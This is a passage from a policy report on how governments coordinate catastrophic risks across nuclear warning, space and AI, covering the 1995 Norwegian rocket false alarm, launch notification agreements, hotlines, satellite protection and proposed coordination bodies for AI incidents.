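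Separate domains also make it clearer who must act. A satellite operator who knows that the timing error is theirs will fix it, while a committee of three agencies may discuss which of them should pay. Separation can contain failures too. If nuclear warning, satellite operations and AI testing all relied on one office's assessment, a mistake in it would reach all three, as the British pandemic scenario reached every local planner.

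The bound on total risk allows a rough comparison of a merger's benefits and harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that three domains' own hazards add up to 0.0003 a year and failed assumptions add another 0.0003. If a merger halved the risk from failed assumptions but distracted specialists enough to double the risk from the hazards they already manage, the total would rise from 0.0006 to 0.00075. The merger would reduce the total only if the risk from the domains' own hazards grew by less than 50%. Nobody has measured either effect, but the example shows that closing gaps is not enough to justify a merger.

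Separate organisations contain little where the equipment is already connected, as it was in the constructed satellite case.

### Coordination without merger

Governments can connect specialists without putting them in one department. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* explains that FEMA has often helped to coordinate federal action in emergencies outside ordinary disaster law. It has done this without absorbing the other agencies involved. Representative Scott Peters's House bill, the *National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security Act of 2026*, would add coordination on resilience to the National Security Act of 1947. The committee in the original 2022 bill would have been another way to coordinate.

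| Design | What it can see | What it can compel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assessor, such as RAND's team or the British risk assessors | Research and whatever agencies share, usually one hazard at a time | Usually nothing beyond a report or a ranking | The American assessment was late and had little visible effect; the British one ranked pandemics highly but chose the wrong scenario |
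| Lead minister or chief risk officer | Plans across departments, including secrets if cleared | Meetings and answers, if the head of government gives support | Britain rejected a chief risk officer, and its head of resilience is too recent to judge |
| Independent statutory body | Whatever the law entitles it to see | Possibly a public reply, but not action | Britain has not created one for all hazards; financial councils are a partial guide |
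| Merged department | In principle, everything its agencies know | Orders, budgets and transfers of staff | FEMA weakened after its merger, while the protected Coast Guard performed well |

People can ignore a coordinating body. Britain's Climate Change Committee, an independent statutory adviser, is harder to ignore because the government must respond publicly to its progress reports. A similar requirement could apply to reports from a body for nuclear, AI and space risks.

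Such an office could ask each community to write down its assumptions about the other two, then ask the people responsible for those systems whether the assumptions are true. In the constructed case, the satellite operator could then have corrected the AI evaluator's assumption about outages. The office would not need to run anything or predict every combination, but to collect the nuclear staff's assumptions it would need cleared members and a legal right to see secret rules.

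## Notices, hotlines and talks between governments

On 25 January 1995 a research rocket took off from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified other governments five weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crew, who saw the rocket climb and raised an alarm. A national office for catastrophic risk could not have prevented this, because the people who knew about the rocket worked for a different government from the crew who needed to know.

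### The path of the Norwegian notice

The Norwegian Foreign Ministry sent its letter, dated 21 December 1994, to the foreign embassies in Oslo. It announced three rockets, one of them a four-stage Black Brant XII, and warned ships where the spent stages might fall. It gave no launch time because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. The rocket could go up on any of 27 days between 5 a.m. and noon, a total of 189 hours. The letter said no reply was necessary.

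The notice had to pass from Oslo to the Russian embassy, the Foreign Ministry in Moscow, the armed forces, the headquarters of the early-warning army and finally the radar station at Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola peninsula. If each of these five handovers worked 95% of the time (an invented figure), the notice would arrive only about 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). Nobody has established where it stopped. Chatham House cites one account that blames the Russian Foreign Ministry and another, from the US senator Pat Roberts, in which the letter "got lost in the mail". Another possibility is that an official filed it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than usual.

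Norwegian scientists had launched 607 rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American history project. That record may have convinced everyone that the notices were getting through. But earlier notices could have been lost without anyone finding out, because the earlier rockets were smaller and less likely to cause alarm. Norway did not ask for acknowledgement and had no way to check whether its notices had arrived.

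Even within one army, a commander can fail to give notice. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a case from January 1978. When a senior party official visited a Soviet radar site, its commander ran a training programme for the visitor without telling his superiors, and the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

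### Twenty-four minutes

The Black Brant lifted off at about 7:24 a.m. Norwegian time and headed towards the North Pole, peaking at about 1,500 kilometres. On radar it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The Olenegorsk crew reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* recounts that the general on duty sent the alert to the highest levels, possibly because a single nuclear explosion high above Russia might disable its radars just before a larger attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), a commander reportedly mistook the rocket's used stages for extra warheads as they fell away.

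Bruce Blair, the nuclear command specialist, and two co-authors wrote in 1997 that officers took about eight minutes to work out that the rocket was heading out to sea, a few minutes before their deadline to respond. The rocket fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

Later that day the Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had intercepted the rocket. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. According to the Oslo Nuclear Project, which has studied the incident in Norwegian archives, the report shocked the authorities in Oslo because they had given Russia notice. The next day President Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to follow the rocket with his military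 leaders.

### How dangerous it was

Some accounts describe a narrow escape from nuclear war. A history page from EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* says Russian forces went on full alert and Yeltsin retrieved launch codes. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the competing versions. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, heard that the alert did not reach the missile crews. Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

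Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin on the day of the launch. Some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the briefcase to him the next day. Podvig's source is a private message from Blair in 2014, which is thin evidence but interesting because Blair had helped to publicise the more alarming version. Yeltsin also had a motive to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was making the Russian army look weak, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that the briefcase was a useful reminder of Russia's power. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out that the government has never officially disclosed the details. The Russian military insisted that its system had worked as it should.

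Even if Yeltsin did use the briefcase that morning, it could not have launched missiles by itself. Under the procedure Russia inherited from the Soviet Union, leaders would first send a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's territory. No account suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command. Russian satellites monitoring the American missile fields also detected no launches.

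The 1995 incident was therefore probably much less dangerous than its reputation suggests. This also weakens Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's fault-tree model of mistaken launches, which used the incident as its only evidence of how a leader responds to a false warning in calm times. If the alarm never reached Yeltsin, the incident doesn't show how a leader would respond.

A similar mistake might be more dangerous now, because since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks this may be a declaration meant to keep enemies guessing and that the old procedure may still be in place, but outsiders cannot be sure.

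### What governments repaired

Norway changed its notification procedure after the incident. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages around the clock without going through embassies. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Norway was not a party to it, and it did not cover research rockets. Chatham House found in 2022 that Norway and Russia still had no comparable direct link between centres.

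The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended the idea to more countries. Its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and to give the type of vehicle, the launch area and the planned direction. The Code is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not name research rockets that fall back to Earth, so a country would have to choose to announce one like the Black Brant.

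In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to the most ambitious remedy, a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and share data from their warning systems as launches happened. The two countries had tried something similar around New Year 2000, when Russian officers worked at a base in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm. The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments disagreed about taxes and legal liability, and then relations worsened. Even with the centre, an American officer in Moscow could have explained a rocket like the one in 1995 only if the American scientists involved had told the military about it.

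| Arrangement | What it covers | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | In force; it has no end date and did not depend on New START |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Operating, with more than 140 members; China, Pakistan and North Korea are outside it |
| Joint data exchange centre, 2000 | Live American and Russian warning data | Never opened |
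| Open Skies Treaty and Vienna Document | Observation flights and information on conventional forces | The United States and Russia have left the first; Russia has stopped taking part in the second |

The notification channel has worked even during a war. In November 2024 Russia gave the United States about half an hour's notice before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not require notice for a missile of that range.

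### Why hotlines help less than notices

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, but nobody used it during the false alarm of November 1979. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation chronology calls this "culpable negligence", since the hotline existed to prevent that kind of disaster. The criticism is a little harsh, because officers needed only six minutes to confirm with their own sensors that the alarm was false. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Soviet leaders for days. Neither side used the hotline then either, although there was enough time to do so.

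A government's denial during a missile alarm is weak evidence because an attacker would also deny attacking. Suppose, with invented figures, that an innocent government would say "those are not our missiles" 95 times in 100, and an attacking government would say it 90 times in 100. The denial then lowers the odds of an attack by only about 5 per cent (0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95). Advance notice of a launch is more useful because a radar crew can compare it with what they see. An attacker could send a false notice, but notice of one rocket would not explain a hundred rockets on the radar.

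Hotlines are better for stopping a fight that both sides want to end. In May 2025 the heads of military operations in India and Pakistan used theirs to agree a ceasefire. Hotlines don't help if one side won't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Satellites nobody should touch

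The 1995 notice concerned a single rocket, but several newer proposals are meant to settle in advance how governments would interpret a whole class of events, starting with attacks on satellites. In November 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggested that governments treat some satellites that support nuclear forces as off-limits. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, summarized the message as "Don't touch these because you might start a nuclear war." States with anti-satellite weapons would have to agree to this. The agreement would address the danger that James Acton describes, in which one side disables a satellite for conventional military reasons and the other fears a nuclear strike.

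A government that lists its most important satellites also gives its enemy a list of targets in case the agreement fails. The government may be tempted to add satellites that mainly serve conventional forces. The agreement would also be hard to follow during a war. Russian commanders, for example, would have to leave alone a satellite that was helping to shoot down their missiles.

Governments would find it easiest to agree to protect communications satellites, because the United States has been moving nuclear traffic away from most conventional traffic. Warning satellites have a larger conventional role, so an enemy would be less willing to spare them, although losing one could cause more alarm. A ban on disabling more than a small share of a large constellation might be easier to accept than a ban on interfering with any of its satellites.

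There are partial precedents. According to Wan, Russia and the United States held initial discussions in 2021 on putting nuclear command systems off-limits to cyber operations. In 2022, 155 countries supported a United Nations resolution against tests in which a missile launched from the ground destroys a satellite. But of the four countries that have destroyed their own satellites in tests, the United States voted for it, Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution also does not cover jamming or weapons already in orbit.

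### Mapping scenarios together

A list of protected satellites helps only with dangers that someone has already recognised. Wan wants states to jointly map possible routes to nuclear escalation, including those through space, computer networks and AI. Each government would explain, as far as it could, what it uses certain systems for, how much it values them and which actions it would find most threatening. Wan would start with allies and other friendly states, using war games and joint exercises, and bring in rivals when relations improve. Companies, outside experts and countries without nuclear weapons would also take part.

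Such talks could prevent misunderstandings about unannounced manoeuvres near satellites with both conventional and nuclear roles. The country making the manoeuvre might consider it routine, while the satellite's owner might see it as preparation for an attack. Allies talking among themselves would learn little about how Russia or China would see it, and their judgements matter most. Another obstacle, according to Wan, is that governments are confident they can control escalation, so they have less reason to study how they might fail to do so.

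Governments could write some of the results into existing agreements. In 2021 Norway and Russia updated their agreement on incidents at sea to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles, and expanded the area it covers. Wan suggests revisiting the 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities in a similar way. That agreement already restricts harmful interference with the other side's command networks, so its parties would be extending an accepted rule to satellites and software.

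Shared expectations also depend on knowing what has happened. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, mainstream broadcasters on both sides showed AI-generated material about victories that never happened. India's chief of defence staff said the armed forces had to devote substantial resources to countering it. After meetings in Stockholm and Islamabad that spring, *From Stockholm to Islamabad*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, argued that resilient communication requires regular dialogue and a common vocabulary as well as hotlines. The group thinks smaller states and private organisations could keep talking when official channels stall. They could correct a false story over a few days, but would have little chance of doing so during a missile alarm.

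### What satellite operators could do alone

Some measures need no agreement with a rival. At the January 2026 meeting of nuclear, space and commercial experts, participants proposed beacons on satellites, minimum distances that a country would impose on its own spacecraft, and much more sharing of tracking data. Brett and Samson also list radiation protection for satellites beyond the traditional military ones, and licences conditional on accurate descriptions of a satellite's orbit. Licensing agencies, companies and armed forces could each adopt some of these measures, which would make it easier to distinguish a fault or a drifting satellite from an attack.

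The participants also wanted operators to give advance notice of their activities whenever possible. This measure comes closest to supplying what was missing in the constructed satellite case, and the Norwegian letter shows why recipients should have to acknowledge the notice.

Armed forces want freedom to move their satellites and have reasons to hide some of them, and countries that break the existing norms face few consequences. The proposals also came from a brainstorming session, and some conflict. One was to rely less on space, while another was to build more backups there for nuclear command. A second meeting, outside the United States in spring 2027, should bring in more international views.

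### Checking a rival's military AI

Arms control treaties usually depend on measuring physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will give dangerous advice in a crisis.

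The paper recommends that AI researchers work with arms control specialists on substitutes, such as tamper-resistant monitoring of the computing power that armed forces use for AI. It also recommends that governments agree, before they deploy AI systems, how they would communicate after an accident. If an AI-controlled weapon hit the wrong target, its owner would have to convince the other side that this was a mistake, and might not be able to explain it.

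Computing power may be the wrong thing to measure for nuclear warning. The paper presents the idea that more computing power makes military systems more dangerous as an untested hypothesis. A tool that ranks radar tracks could be small enough to escape a limit on computing power. Governments also fear that inspections would reveal weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, and that software would probably be harder to verify than biology. Until better tools exist, governments could exchange information about their military AI without agreeing to limit it.

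### The American–Chinese AI channel

The United States and China have started to talk about AI incidents but have agreed to little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The November meeting in Shenzhen added only general statements about guardrails and human control, and neither side's written account includes the broadest one, on military decisions.

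None of this establishes that a false nuclear warning or a satellite failure would count as an AI incident. The difficulty is practical as well as legal, because the people involved may not know at first that AI is the cause. In the constructed case, officers would see silent satellites and a probable launch. They would discover the AI tool's mistake later, perhaps after the other side had noticed the officers' forces going on alert. The two governments could avoid this problem by letting either side use the channel for any unexplained event in which AI might have played a part.

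Governments may also be reluctant to use a channel for reporting AI failures. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026 was clearly an AI failure with possible international consequences, but to report it, American officials would have had to tell Beijing that they had nearly boarded one of its ships and reveal something about how their analysts work. A channel could still have helped if the boarding had gone ahead, because an explanation might have limited China's response.

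### Where the United Nations discusses each subject

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* claims that international talks on nuclear weapons, cyber security and space "remain siloed". A list of the main United Nations bodies and related treaty meetings gives the claim some support.

| Subject | Main forums | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty; the Conference on Disarmament | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty; the Conference needs consensus |
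| Space | A working group on preventing an arms race; a separate committee on peaceful uses | One satellite can fall under both |
| Military AI | Talks on autonomous weapons; General Assembly resolutions | The talks belong to a treaty on conventional weapons |
| Civilian AI | A scientific panel and a global dialogue, both created in 2025 | Their mandates exclude military uses |

An AI tool that helps officers judge a missile warning doesn't clearly fit anywhere in this table. It isn't a weapon or a civilian product, and the nuclear and space forums would each cover only part of the problem.

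The division is not complete, however. The Outer Space Treaty deals with nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Security Council voted on the same subject in 2024. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, although several nuclear-armed states opposed it. The Global Challenges Foundation report acknowledges that diplomats have discussed this use of AI, but describes their focus as too narrow. The claim of division holds better for all the subjects together than for any two of them. Wan wrote both this report and the SIPRI paper, which the same foundation supported, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

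Separate forums have some advantages. A deadlock over nuclear weapons does not have to stop progress on space, and specialists can negotiate technical details. A single forum for everything would give each government more opportunities to block an agreement. Wan proposes a more modest step: regular meetings between the people who chair the different UN processes. They could begin with questions that no single process covers. Wan also wants a body to review new technology regularly for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as scientific advisers do for the treaty on chemical weapons. Governments would have to approve this body, and those with nuclear weapons may not welcome outside scrutiny of their plans.

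### A register of planned responses

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines AI companies' safety policies, which concentrate on preventing disasters and contain little about how companies, regulators and others would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha looks for remedies in older fields. Nuclear safety has an international scale for classifying accidents, so officials in different countries do not have to negotiate what "serious" means during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks within a set time. In the United States, a designated agency brings together the owners and operators in each critical industry.

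The proposed equivalent for AI is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts, and exercises would test them. A company with a good plan might get access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised.

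Companies have reasons to resist, because each pays for its own preparation while everyone benefits, and a precise promise limits what managers can do later. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing enough when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe. AI companies are in a similar position, because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and do not know how the others would respond. A registry would reduce their uncertainty about each other's responses, but not their disagreement about risks.

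A scenario library could also create false confidence. An organisation may file an impressive plan it cannot carry out, just as many countries still lack the capacity to do what they promised under the International Health Regulations. A poorly chosen library would also direct everyone's attention to the wrong scenarios, as Britain's pandemic planning did. Mengesha proposes starting with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, then revising the library as participants learn.

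The proposal does not cover nuclear command. Health officials may have a day to report an outbreak, but nuclear warning officers have minutes, so they would have to compare plans beforehand. In the constructed case, the filed plans would show that the satellite operator and the AI evaluator make conflicting assumptions about outages. The nuclear staff could not publish their own rules, but they could file one unclassified request that operators tell them before doing anything that might stop several satellites from transmitting at once.
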